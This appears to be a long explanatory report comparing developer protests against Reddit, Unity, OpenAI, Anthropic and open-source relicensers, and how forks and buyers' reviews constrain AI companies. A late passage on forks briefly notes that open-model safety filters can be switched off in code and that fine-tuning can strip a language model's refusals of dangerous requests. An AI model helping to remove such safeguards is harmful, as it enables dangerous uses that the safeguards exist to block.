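The people who cancelled ChatGPT objected to what OpenAI had agreed to do for the Pentagon. Developers more often protest when a company changes the rules for them, by raising a price, closing an interface or withdrawing a model their products depend on. Two such protests in 2023, against the discussion site Reddit and the game-engine company Unity, ended very differently, and the reasons help explain which decisions developers have since been able to change at AI companies.

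### Reddit keeps its charges

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, run by unpaid moderators. For years it let outside developers build apps on its API for free. In April 2023 it announced that it would start charging, partly because AI companies were collecting its users' posts as training data without paying. On 31 May Christian Selig, who made the popular iPhone app Apollo, disclosed that the price would be $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo sent about seven billion requests a month, so it would owe about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. The charges would begin on 1 July.

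About a week later, Reddit exempted non-commercial apps that help blind people and others with disabilities use the site, and said most moderators' tools would stay free. The main protest followed on 12 June, when more than 8,000 subreddits went private or stopped accepting posts, most of them for two days. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told staff that the protest would pass and had not significantly affected revenue. When some moderators kept their communities closed, Reddit warned that it could replace them. Apollo and several other apps shut down at the end of June, and the charges took effect as planned.

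The protest did not stop Reddit from growing. The site averaged 73.1 million daily users in the last quarter of 2023, 27% more than a year earlier, and its revenue for the year rose 21% to $804 million. Control over the API became a source of income early in 2024, when Reddit agreed to license its posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. The company listed on the stock market that March. Reddit may still have lost experienced moderators, which these figures don't measure.

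### Unity withdraws its fee

Studios use Unity's engine to build games, and in 2023 they paid for it by subscription. On 12 September that year, Unity announced a runtime fee of up to $0.20 for each new installation of a game that had passed certain revenue and installation thresholds. The fee would start on 1 January 2024 and cover new installations of games already on sale. Millions of people may install a free mobile game that earns only a few cents from the average player, so even a small fee per installation could take much of the game's income.

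Mega Crit, the studio behind *Slay the Spire*, said it would move its next game to another engine unless Unity fully reversed the change. A group of mobile studios, including Voodoo and Azur Games, switched off Unity's advertising in their games.

Unity apologised on 17 September and published new terms on 22 September. It exempted studios using the free version of its engine and limited the fee to games built with engine versions released from 2024 onwards. Studios could instead pay 2.5% of a game's revenue if that was less. The chief executive, John Riccitiello, left in October. On 12 September 2024, a year after the original announcement, Unity cancelled the fee for games and instead raised subscription prices by 8% for its Pro plan and 25% for its Enterprise plan.

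Some developers had already moved. The GMTK Game Jam is an annual online contest to build a game in a few days. In July 2023, two months before the announcement, 59% of entries used Unity and 19% used Godot, a free open-source engine. In the next contest, in August 2024, Unity's share was 43% and Godot's was 37%. Contestants start from nothing, so they can switch engines far more easily than a studio with years of code. Unity was much stronger among commercial games. The market research firm Video Game Insights estimated that about half of the games released in 2024 on Steam, the largest PC games store, used Unity, and about 5% used Godot. But a commercial game takes years to make, so many of those studios had chosen their engine before the dispute. Mega Crit did make *Slay the Spire 2* with Godot.

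### Why the two protests ended differently

Unity's customers had usable alternatives. Most studios could not move a nearly finished game to another engine, but they could build the next one with Godot or with Unreal Engine, which many large studios already used. A Reddit user could open an account on a smaller site such as Lemmy in a few minutes, but the other members and years of archived posts would still be on Reddit, so leaving was of little use unless much of the community left too.

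Reddit and Unity also earned their money from different people. Reddit sold adverts, which most of its audience saw on its own website or app. Apollo's users did not see them, so Reddit lost little if they left and gained if some moved to the official app. Studios paid Unity for subscriptions and carried its adverts in their games.

Unity's original fee also applied to games already on sale. App developers could avoid Reddit's charges by shutting down before 1 July, as Selig did, but a studio that had priced and released a game years earlier, without expecting such a fee, could avoid Unity's only by taking the game off sale. Even studios with no plans to use Unity again therefore had a reason to protest. Unity had told developers in 2019 that they could keep the terms that came with their version of the engine, so the change looked like a broken promise. Unity dropped the plan to charge for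 existing games within ten days, long before it dropped the fee altogether.

Both groups of protesters controlled something the company needed. Moderators could close subreddits, and game developers could switch off Unity's adverts in their games. Reddit could take back control by removing the moderators, but Unity had no way to switch its adverts back on.

Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but all four worked in the same direction. For AI companies, the same factors give developers mixed leverage. Developers can usually switch to a competing model, and those who use an API pay for every request. A rule change can also break finished work, because a developer cannot keep running a closed model after its maker withdraws it. But most developers control nothing that an AI company needs apart from their own spending. Makers of popular coding tools have more influence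 because they decide which models to support and recommend.

### Three reversals at OpenAI

Until March 2023, OpenAI could train its models on data that developers sent through its API unless they opted out. On 1 March it reversed the default and said it would use the data for training only if a customer opted in. It also set a standard 30-day limit on keeping the data. OpenAI said it had spent six months collecting feedback from API customers. Many businesses could not risk sending confidential documents to a supplier that might train on them, so the change addressed a complaint and also removed an obstacle to sales.

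OpenAI did not extend the new default to ordinary ChatGPT users, whose conversations it could still use for training. This difference is consistent with the Unity case, because API customers paid for each request and could take large contracts elsewhere, while most ChatGPT users paid nothing. In the same announcement, OpenAI stopped reviewing developers' applications before launch, saying better automated monitoring made this possible.

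Later that month OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, an early model for writing code whose name the company later reused for its coding agent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used the model and that nobody could reproduce their results without it. Within days OpenAI said researchers could keep using Codex through an access programme, but other users still had to move to newer models.

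The researchers brought OpenAI almost no revenue, since Codex was free during its trial period. But their complaint was precise, other scientists understood it, and OpenAI could resolve it at little cost by keeping an old model running for a small group. A company may concede quickly to such a complaint even when the protesters have little commercial power.

Consumers led the protest over GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users had come to like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that the change had broken their working routines. Others were grieving, including one who wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. By Sunday, Sam Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, raise the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and show users which model was answering,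 according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised plenty of notice if it ever retired the model. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it went ahead with the removal. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but this understates demand among those who had the choice, because free users could not select it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people, but they had too little influence to keep the model a second time. The August 2025 protest had won them six months, which was at least enough time to test a replacement.

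### Anthropic's limits on outside coding tools

The longest dispute between an AI company and its developers in 2026 was about price. Anthropic charges API customers for each token, while subscribers pay a flat $20 to $200 a month to use Claude up to certain limits. Developers had connected their subscriptions to outside harnesses such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. These tools got the flat rate by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, the company's own agent.

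On 9 January 2026 Anthropic blocked unauthorized use of Claude through third-party harnesses. Garry's List (2026), an opinion site critical of the decision, complained that tools stopped working overnight with no warning. Thariq Shihipar, who worked on Claude Code, said these harnesses caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users blamed Claude for the errors. He also acknowledged that the company had banned some accounts by mistake and was restoring them, as reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*.

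David Heinemeier Hansson, the programmer who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Other developers were more sympathetic, and one thought a polite error message was a gentle response to people abusing their subscriptions. Many suspected that cost was the real reason for the block, and one user calculated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, responded by arranging with OpenAI to let subscribers to its Codex agent use their plans inside OpenCode.

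In February Anthropic added the restriction to its consumer terms, allowing subscription logins only in its own products, according to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. Google began blocking similar use of its Gemini subscriptions the same month. *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a post on Google's developer forum, asked the company to slow down heavy users instead of banning them. Developers who left Anthropic over the restriction would have gained nothing by moving to Google, but OpenAI's more permissive policy made their threat to leave much more credible.

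OpenClaw, the tool in that complaint, is an open-source program that can run AI agents day and night. On Friday 3 April, Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would stop covering OpenClaw at noon Pacific time the next day, and would later stop covering other outside harnesses. Subscribers could keep using such tools if they turned on "extra usage", a separate pay-as-you-go charge. One recipient copied the email to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the title *Anthropic no longer allowing Claude Code subscriptions to use OpenClaw*.

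Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for this kind of use and was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) noted that the company had already tightened limits at busy times, and that heavy use by agents could leave less capacity for everyone else. Cherny also said that Claude Code saves computing power by reusing text the model has already processed, which many outside tools did badly. The same request could therefore cost Anthropic more when it came from OpenClaw than from Claude Code.

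The change raised some users' costs by as much as 50 times their previous monthly spending, according to The Next Web (2026). Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* found that an OpenClaw assistant would now cost $25–50 a day, or $750–1,500 over 30 days, compared with $100 or $200 a month for the Claude Max plan that had covered it. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* reported that Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage. Subscribers had to turn on extra usage to claim the credit, according to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026).

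Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He had joined OpenAI in February and so had a commercial reason to criticise Anthropic, but he also had a more specific complaint. Cherny had said publicly that tools could still run Claude through Claude Code's command line, and Steinberger had rebuilt OpenClaw to do this and switched off features that used too many tokens. Anthropic's filters still blocked some of OpenClaw's instructions. Steinberger wrote on Hacker News that Anthropic seemed to be correcting this, "but they've already lost the trust".

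Others in the same discussion blamed the developers. One compared them to people who buy a flat-rate taxi subscription and then send empty cars out on a timer. But rules that may change at short notice are harder for developers to plan around than high prices. Even some developers who accepted that Anthropic had to limit heavy use objected to learning the rules from employees' posts on X, which sometimes contradicted one another.

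### The separate billing plan

Anthropic also removed Claude Code from its $20 plan in April and offered it only on plans starting at $100 a month. It reversed the change after what Dunlap, in *April Showers Heartache on Developers Using Popular Coding Tools*, described as a serious backlash. Orosz (2026) wrote in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* that the removal applied to some paid accounts, so it may not have affected everyone.

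On 13 May Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside tools again from 15 June, but with a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on their plan. It would charge this use against the credit at API prices, and any unused credit would expire at the end of the month. The same rule would apply to scripts that ran Claude Code automatically. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) quoted Lydia Hallie, an Anthropic employee, who stressed that subscribers would pay no more than before.

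The plan would give OpenClaw's users back some of what they had lost in April, but users of tools that had still been drawing on the normal subscription limits would lose a great deal. The code editor company Zed estimated that subscriptions had given people 15 to 30 times as much agent use as the same money would buy through the API. By that estimate, a $20 plan could cover $300–600 of work at API prices, while the new credit would cover $20. Zed (2026) told its users how to avoid the change by running Claude Code in a terminal window inside the editor, and listed other agents they could use in Zed.

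Theo Browne, a developer with a large YouTube audience, said the plan would cut usage by a factor of 25 in several popular tools and accused Anthropic of disguising the cut as free credits. Kun Chen, an independent developer, said the plan had made him more optimistic about OpenAI. Ben Hylak, a co-founder of the monitoring company Raindrop.ai, thought it was either silly or a sign of how short of chips Anthropic was. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that OpenAI took advantage of the anger by offering new business customers two free months of Codex.

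Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. In its notice, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), Anthropic said outside apps would continue to draw on subscription limits for now. (The Agent SDK is a kit for building other programs on the software behind Claude Code.) The makers of Conductor (2026), an affected coding tool, told users that Anthropic had delayed the change indefinitely. In November, OpenClaw's documentation, *Anthropic*, still described the separate billing as paused.

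In October Anthropic introduced monthly API credits after all, this time without reducing what subscriptions cover. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for Max subscribers, the same amounts as in the May plan, on top of their existing limits. Team plans receive $20 or $100 per seat, up to $500 in total. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan receive no credit, but their subscriptions still cover the uses that the May plan would have billed separately.

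Anthropic kept its main restriction. Its *Legal and compliance* rules still bar outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or routing customers' requests through subscription accounts without going through Anthropic's software. This probably explains why the pause did not help everyone. Three weeks after the pause, Junaid connected a Claude subscription to a harness called Pi and still received a warning that Anthropic would bill the usage separately by the token (*Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, 2026).

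### Did developers leave, and did it matter?

The usage figures from the dispute are weak evidence of how many developers left. OpenCode's stars on GitHub, where users bookmark projects they like, rose from 39,800 to 71,900 in one month. Garry's List cites that rise as evidence of how fast OpenCode was already growing when Anthropic blocked it, so the rise can't be attributed to the block. People can also star a program without ever installing it.

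Installations might be a better measure, but the available numbers are hard to believe. Lewis Liu's *Claude was the nice guy of AI* cites an unnamed analysis in which Claude Code fell from about 12 million installations in the week of 26 April to 7 million a week later, while OpenAI's Codex rose from 6 million to 86 million. The number of people using Codex is very unlikely to have risen fourteenfold in a week. Install counts often include automatic updates and servers that download the same program many times a day, and Liu acknowledged that the counting method had affected the result.

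Liu said his own company, which had relied on Claude alone, began using GPT and Gemini as well, mainly because customers complained that its product had become slow and inconsistent. He shared other developers' worries about Anthropic's control over outside tools, but they mattered less to the decision than reliability.

Anthropic may have saved money when some protesters left. A subscriber might pay $200 a month and use tokens that would cost $1,000 through the API. If serving those tokens costs Anthropic 40% of the API price, it spends $400 and loses $200 a month on that subscriber. In this respect OpenClaw's heaviest users resembled the people who read Reddit through Apollo, and Anthropic had good reason to let them go. The main risk was that some of them also influenced what their employers bought.

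Anthropic gave no reason when it paused the May plan, so the protest deserves only part of the credit. The company had also recently secured access to SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 AI chips, which would have made heavy use easier to tolerate. But it already had that agreement when it announced the plan in May, and it paused the plan a month later, after developers had complained and OpenAI had begun courting them. Competition probably made those complaints harder to ignore.

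GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, faced similar complaints that spring. In April it announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would move from flat fees to charges based on use, citing rising computing costs. Dunlap reported increases of up to 900% for some heavy users of Claude models. Developers said they felt betrayed, but in early May Orosz still expected the new pricing to begin on 1 June.

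### The cases compared

Most of these demands were about developers' own costs or access to a product, and none were for a company to be more careful about what it released. The June 2026 protest over Fable 5's hidden limits was about a safeguard, but developers wanted fewer restrictions or more openness about them. Times in the table run from the public announcement to the concession unless stated otherwise.

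| Case | Demand | Concession | Time taken | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's API charges, 2023 | Drop or reduce the charges | Exemptions for accessibility apps and moderators' tools; charges for commercial apps stayed | About a week after the price became public, before the blackout | Price and access |
| Unity's runtime fee, 2023 | Withdraw the fee | Softer terms, then cancellation with higher subscription prices | 10 days for the softer terms; a year for the cancellation | Price |
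| OpenAI's use of API data, 2023 | Stop training on customers' data by default | Training only if the customer opts in | About six months of collecting feedback | Data use |
| OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex, 2023 | Keep the model available | Continued access for researchers only | A few days | Access |
| OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | Bring the model back | Return for paying users until February 2026 | Three days | Access |
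| Anthropic's block on outside tools, 2026 | Let subscriptions work in any tool | Use through Anthropic's own software; direct logins still banned | About five months, including the April cutoff | Price and access |
| Claude Code's removal from the $20 plan, 2026 | Restore it | Restored | Less than a month | Price and access |
| Anthropic's separate billing plan, 2026 | Drop the plan | Paused; extra credits for some plans in October | 33 days | Price |
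| GitHub Copilot's usage charges, 2026 | Keep flat fees | None by early May | Not applicable | Price |

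## Open-source licence changes and the forks that followed

If a company puts later versions of an open-source project under stricter terms, users can copy the last open version and continue the project themselves. An open-source licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code for any purpose, and the owner normally cannot take back that permission for a version it has already released. Studios that were angry with Unity could build their next game with another engine, but they could not continue developing Unity's engine themselves.

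This makes their threat to leave unusually powerful. A new fork does everything the original does, so customers lose very little by switching, and the company has to compete with a free version of its own product.

Even deleting open-source code does not end the permission to reuse it. In autumn 2026 Siemens removed OpenRadioss, a program for simulating how structures deform, from GitHub and pointed its users to a proprietary product. Within days the foundation behind the Rocky Linux operating system said it would continue the open code under the name OpenCourant, according to OpenNET's *Проект Rocky Linux анонсировал OpenCourant, форк OpenRadioss* (2026). *Rocky Linux Rescues OpenRadioss From Siemens' Dumpster* (Hall, 2026) describes contributors helping to restore builds and missing components, which took more work than restoring a backup.

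### What a fork needs

The right to copy a project's code does not cover all of the project's other assets. Robertson (2026), in *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, compared seven forks and considered the project's name, web domain and update channel separately from the code. A company that retains control of the update channel can keep sending its own version to every user who does not switch to the fork.

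A fork also needs maintainers, but they don't have to come from the original project. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, studied three forks for CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities. Valkey, a fork of the database Redis, had 29 regular contributors in its first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis. OpenTofu, a fork of the infrastructure tool Terraform, had 31 regular contributors in its first year, and none had worked on Terraform. They had to learn the code from scratch but produced a working product within months.

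On OpenTofu's website, three companies pledged to cover 13 full-time staff for at least five years: five each from Spacelift and env0, and three from Scalr. If each person cost $200,000 a year, the pledges would be worth $13 million over five years.

Users also want some assurance that a fork's owner will not change the licence as the original project's owner did. OpenTofu and Valkey both went to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts projects for many companies. Foster found that these two forks drew regular contributors from more organisations than OpenSearch, a fork of the search engine Elasticsearch. Amazon owned OpenSearch for its first three years.

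Finally, enough users must move. Redis shows how much this depends on the other conditions, because two groups forked the same version within days of each other in March 2024. DeVault (2024), in *Redict is an independent, copyleft fork of Redis®*, offered a non-commercial fork whose licence required later changes to remain free software. Large companies backed the other fork, Valkey. *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (Linuxiac, 2026) reported that DeVault closed Redict in November 2026 because it had not built a sustainable community, and that its maintainers advised remaining users to move to Valkey. DeVault blamed Valkey's success and Redis's return to an open licence. Money was a large difference between the two forks, though their licences also differed.

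Most licence changes do not lead to a lasting fork. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018, and found only five sustained forks, all following licence changes by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis.

### Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis

Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp had each paid for much or most of the work on a popular program, and all three objected that other firms were selling services based on it. Elastic objected to Amazon's hosted version of Elasticsearch. Redis, whose database keeps frequently used data in memory so that websites respond quickly, objected to cloud companies in general. HashiCorp makes Terraform, which sets up servers and other infrastructure from written instructions. In Computing's *HashiCorp drops open source for 'source available'*, HashiCorp co-founder Armon Dadgar criticised vendors that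 used open-source work for commercial goals "without providing material contributions back".

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter licence | February 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Fork | OpenSearch, April 2021 | OpenTofu, August 2023 | Valkey, March 2024 |
| Regular outside contributors' share of commits in the year before | 1% | 1% | 54% |
| Main early contributor to the fork | Amazon, 80% of added lines | Spacelift, 55% of added lines | Amazon, 13 of 29 regular contributors |
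| Company's return to an open licence | August 2024 | None | May 2025 |

(A commit is one saved set of changes to the code.)

The Terraform users who founded OpenTofu published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to restore an open licence before they forked the software. The new licence barred uses that competed with HashiCorp, and they argued that its wording was so vague that no business relying on Terraform could be sure it would never count as a competitor. More than 100 companies backed them, and engineers started work on the fork before HashiCorp's deadline to respond so that they would lose no time if it refused. HashiCorp did not reply, and the founders announced the fork on 25 August 2023, 15 days after the licence change. A usable version followed in January 2024.

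Redis had also promised in 2018 that its core database would keep its permissive licence, so its decision, like Unity's, looked like a broken promise. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, had said he would not be surprised if Amazon sponsored a fork. A week later, FOSS Force (2024) reported that Amazon, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap were supporting a fork called Valkey.

Companies as well as volunteers therefore drove these forks. Amazon created OpenSearch to keep selling a search service to its cloud customers. Engineers from Amazon, Google, Huawei and Tencent did much of the early work on Valkey. The giant cloud companies played little part in OpenTofu, but Spacelift, env0 and Scalr all sold services built around Terraform and competed with HashiCorp. Ordinary developers got an open version in each case largely because firms with engineers to spare wanted one too. Developers with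 a grievance that costs no large company any money would find it much harder to attract 13 full-time staff.

### Why Elastic and Redis returned

Elastic and Redis both returned to open-source licensing by adding the AGPL as an option alongside their stricter licences. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the modified code. Neither company restored its old permissive terms, which had let cloud firms keep their changes private.

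In the announcement on Elastic's website, its founder, Shay Banon, denied that the 2021 licence change had been a mistake. He said the company had expected a fork and that the plan, though painful, had worked, because Amazon had put its effort into OpenSearch and customers no longer confused its service with Elastic's. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) similarly said that Redis had achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but that the licence change "hurt our relationship with the Redis community".

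By these accounts, the companies wanted the fork and could return to open licences once the cloud firms had left. Executives have a reason to describe a reversal as a success, so Trollope's admission of damage is more persuasive than either claim of victory. Redis also returned after 13 months, while its fork was growing quickly. The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* put Valkey at more than 700 contributors by then. Staff also played a part. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and had rejoined the company in late 2024, wrote on his blog, antirez, that he could not take credit for the decision but hoped he had contributed a little.

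A healthy fork does not always lead the company to restore its original licence. IBM announced in April 2024 that it would buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion and completed the purchase in February 2025. Voss noted afterwards that Terraform was still not under its original licence. OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, has continued development and released version 1.13 in September 2026. Linuxiac's *OpenTofu 1.13 IaC Tool Brings Windows ARM64 Support, Smarter Planning* (2026) lists the new features.

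Redis's return to an open-source licence may not be permanent. DeVault advised against going back to Redis because its contributors must sign an agreement that could let the company change the licence again.

### What the changes cost the companies

The financial evidence shows neither great damage nor much benefit to companies that relicensed, so it gives others no strong reason to avoid doing the same. RedMonk's *Software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, the only four public companies RedMonk could find that had made such a change. Revenue kept growing at about the same rate as before the change. MongoDB's value rose steeply, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell.

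RedMonk, an analyst firm that had three of the four companies as clients, acknowledged the limits of this comparison. Many other things affected the companies' results, and nobody knows how they would have done under their old licences. Confluent changed its licence before it published accounts, so there was no earlier period to compare. The sample excluded Redis because it is privately owned. Figures like these could easily fail to show a modest loss of customers to a fork, or a modest gain from keeping competitors out.

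The loss of outside labour is easier to see at Redis. In the year before the licence change, 12 regular contributors from outside the company made 54% of the commits, although Redis's own staff added far more lines of code. In the six months after it, no outsider made more than a few commits. Redis's employees roughly doubled their rate of commits, but by Foster's figures the project's total still fell by about 30%. Elastic and HashiCorp had almost no outside contributors to lose. A company that does all the work itself therefore risks less by changing its licence. Foster advised businesses to check who contributes to a project before they depend on it.

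Users have moved more slowly than contributors. In a 2026 JetBrains survey of about 3,500 people who use Django, a kit for building websites, 53% used Redis to store temporary data and 7% used Valkey, more than two years after the fork. OpenLogic's *Top open source databases* put OpenSearch's usage in 2024 at roughly half of Elasticsearch's, three years after that fork. People who try Valkey seem to like it. In the 2025 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 65% of those who had used Valkey in the past year wanted to continue, compared with 55% for Redis. But only 5% of everyone who answered the question wanted to use Valkey in the coming year, compared with 24% for Redis.

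Large buyers can still move many users at once. Cloud.gov, the US government's hosting platform for federal agencies, is replacing Redis with Valkey and has told existing users to migrate by 15 January 2027, according to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026). Those users ran Redis through Amazon's ElastiCache, so Redis the company may lose little revenue when they leave. Its spokesman Messick complained in 2024 that a major American company, after using Redis for years, found it had been paying Google.

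In *ValkeyConf 2026*, a post on the project's own website, Pham (2026) reported that Valkey had just had its busiest quarter yet for contributions and that AI tools were speeding up the writing of new code. If AI continues to make programming cheaper, small groups may be able to maintain forks that once needed a large company's support.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and Civitai

AI companies that release open-weight models also depend on outside developers, who adapt the models, write tools for them and recommend them to others. In the summer of 2024, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, learned how much it depended on these developers.

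On 12 June Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Researchers and hobbyists could use the model for free, but commercial users needed a paid licence. Small creators paid $20 a month for up to 6,000 images. Within a week Civitai, a popular site for sharing adapted image models, temporarily banned everything based on the new model. It feared that the unclear terms could give Stability control over models that people had adapted from Stable Diffusion 3 or trained on images it generated, and that creators might have to delete their work if they stopped paying.

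Stability revised the licence on 5 July. Individuals and businesses with annual revenue below $1 million could use the model commercially for free, with no cap on images. Stability also said it would not ask people who followed the terms to delete their images or adapted models. Civitai later resumed accepting models based on it.

The protest changed the terms in about three weeks, and Civitai's position explains much of that speed. An image model is worth more when thousands of people publish adapted versions, and many of them did so on Civitai. They could also easily keep using the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion already on their computers. Stability was in a weak position too, because it had run short of money and lost its chief executive in March.

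The model's poor quality also put users off. They had mocked its distorted pictures of people since the first day, and Stability admitted that the release had fallen short of expectations. Many would have stayed with the older models even under a generous licence. On 1 August several of Stable Diffusion's original researchers, who had left to found Black Forest Labs, released a competing model, FLUX.1, which quickly attracted much of the same community. These users moved to a model that a new company had trained with investors' money, whereas Redis's users had continued the existing software without the company behind it.

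### Calling Llama "open source"

Licence disputes in AI are often about what developers may call open. Meta described its Llama 2 language model as open source when it released the weights in July 2023. The licence required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, prohibited certain uses and barred developers from using Llama's output to improve other companies' language models. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open source, objected within days because a licence cannot exclude particular users or purposes under that definition.

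Meta replied that definitions written for ordinary software did not fit AI models. This argument has some merit, since a model's weights are not source code and nobody can read them to see how the model works. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which Llama also did not meet. It requires a company to release the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

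The label matters because developers expect to be able to continue an "open source" project on their own, whatever its maker does next. A business that builds on Llama breaks the licence if it enters a prohibited field, and it needs Meta's permission to use a new version if it has more than 700 million monthly users when that version is released. In ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete with Amazon and Google"*, Messick saw a resemblance to his own company's position, saying that Llama's licence in effect made the model open source for everyone except Google, Amazon and similar firms.

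Meta kept both the label and the 700-million threshold, but it relaxed one restriction in July 2024. The Llama 3.1 licence let developers use the model's output to improve other models as long as they put "Llama" in the new model's name. Developers had wanted this, but it also gave them a reason to choose Llama and spread its name, so Meta might have made the change even if nobody had criticised the restriction.

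### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Open weights can also help a developer depend less on the large AI companies. In March 2026 Cursor, the code editor that OpenAI later threatened to cut off, launched its own coding model, Composer 2. Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but did not mention this in the announcement. A developer worked it out within about a day from a model name in Cursor's API traffic.

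Kimi's licence allowed commercial use, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Cursor's reported revenue was far above the revenue threshold. Some Moonshot employees complained publicly, but the company then congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used the model under an authorised arrangement with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Cursor confirmed that it had built on Kimi, and a co-founder said not naming the base model had been a mistake and promised to name it next time.

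The exposure led Cursor to change what it said it would disclose, but Cursor kept selling the product. Customers could not have learned the model's origin from using it, and the origin matters in practice to some businesses because they have rules about Chinese models. Moonshot had little reason to pursue the matter once the story had publicised Kimi to readers interested in coding models.

Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to build the final model went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That is far more training than most developers could afford, even starting from a free model.

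### Why forks threaten AI companies less

Customers cannot fork a closed model such as Claude, so those who dislike a change in its terms can only complain or move to a competitor.

Developers can keep an open-weight model indefinitely and adapt it to their own work, but they cannot easily produce the next version. Engineers can improve a software fork in small steps, by fixing faults and adding features. A much better model usually requires a new training run, with thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months and a large supply of suitable data, which companies seldom publish with the weights. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that would cost $62 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Employing the staff pledged to OpenTofu for five years, at a hypothetical salary of $200,000 each, would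 cost about a fifth of that sum.

Models also go out of date much faster. OpenTofu's founders could offer a useful product based on Terraform's last open version for months while they learned the code. The leading models on OpenRouter changed completely between February and December 2025. A group that spent a year improving an abandoned model would probably find that most users had switched to other models.

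An AI company that wants stricter terms can keep the existing licence on its old weights and restrict only the next release. Developers' best protection is usually another company's open model, which lasts only as long as somebody pays to train new ones. The threat of a fork is stronger against the software around a model, such as coding agents and the tools that connect models to databases, because a few engineers can continue developing it much as they would any other program.

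A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it has no such control over a forked copy on someone else's computer. The early Stable Diffusion software came with a filter for explicit images that users could switch off by editing a few lines of code. Developers can also train an open language model on a small set of examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests, then share the result.

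If users can keep running an old model, a company may achieve less by making its next one safer. In November 2022 Stability removed most explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users complained that the new version was worse at drawing people and stayed with version 1.5. Two weeks later Stability released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter. Users could avoid the safeguard by keeping the old weights, much as Redis users could avoid the new licence by keeping the old code.

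A company also cannot reliably withdraw a model after someone discovers a serious problem with it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in the public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and recommended that sites stop distributing models based on that version unless those models had added safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed its official copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024 without a public explanation, but other people's copies stayed online.

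## How business and government buyers review AI vendors

Most customers learn about an AI company's conduct from the news. A large business or a government agency can ask the company for documents and refuse to sign a contract until it gets them. But the reviewers work for the buyer, and they concentrate on risks to the buyer.

### From request to renewal

If an insurer's claims department wants to use a model to summarise customers' letters, it files a request, and the insurer's security team sends the supplier a questionnaire. Many buyers base their questionnaires on a shared form. American universities use one called HECVAT, which since 2025 has included questions about AI, such as whether a customer can switch off a product's AI features. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local governments in the United States, publishes a fact sheet that suppliers fill in to describe a system's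 training data, its accuracy and the conditions in which it works badly.

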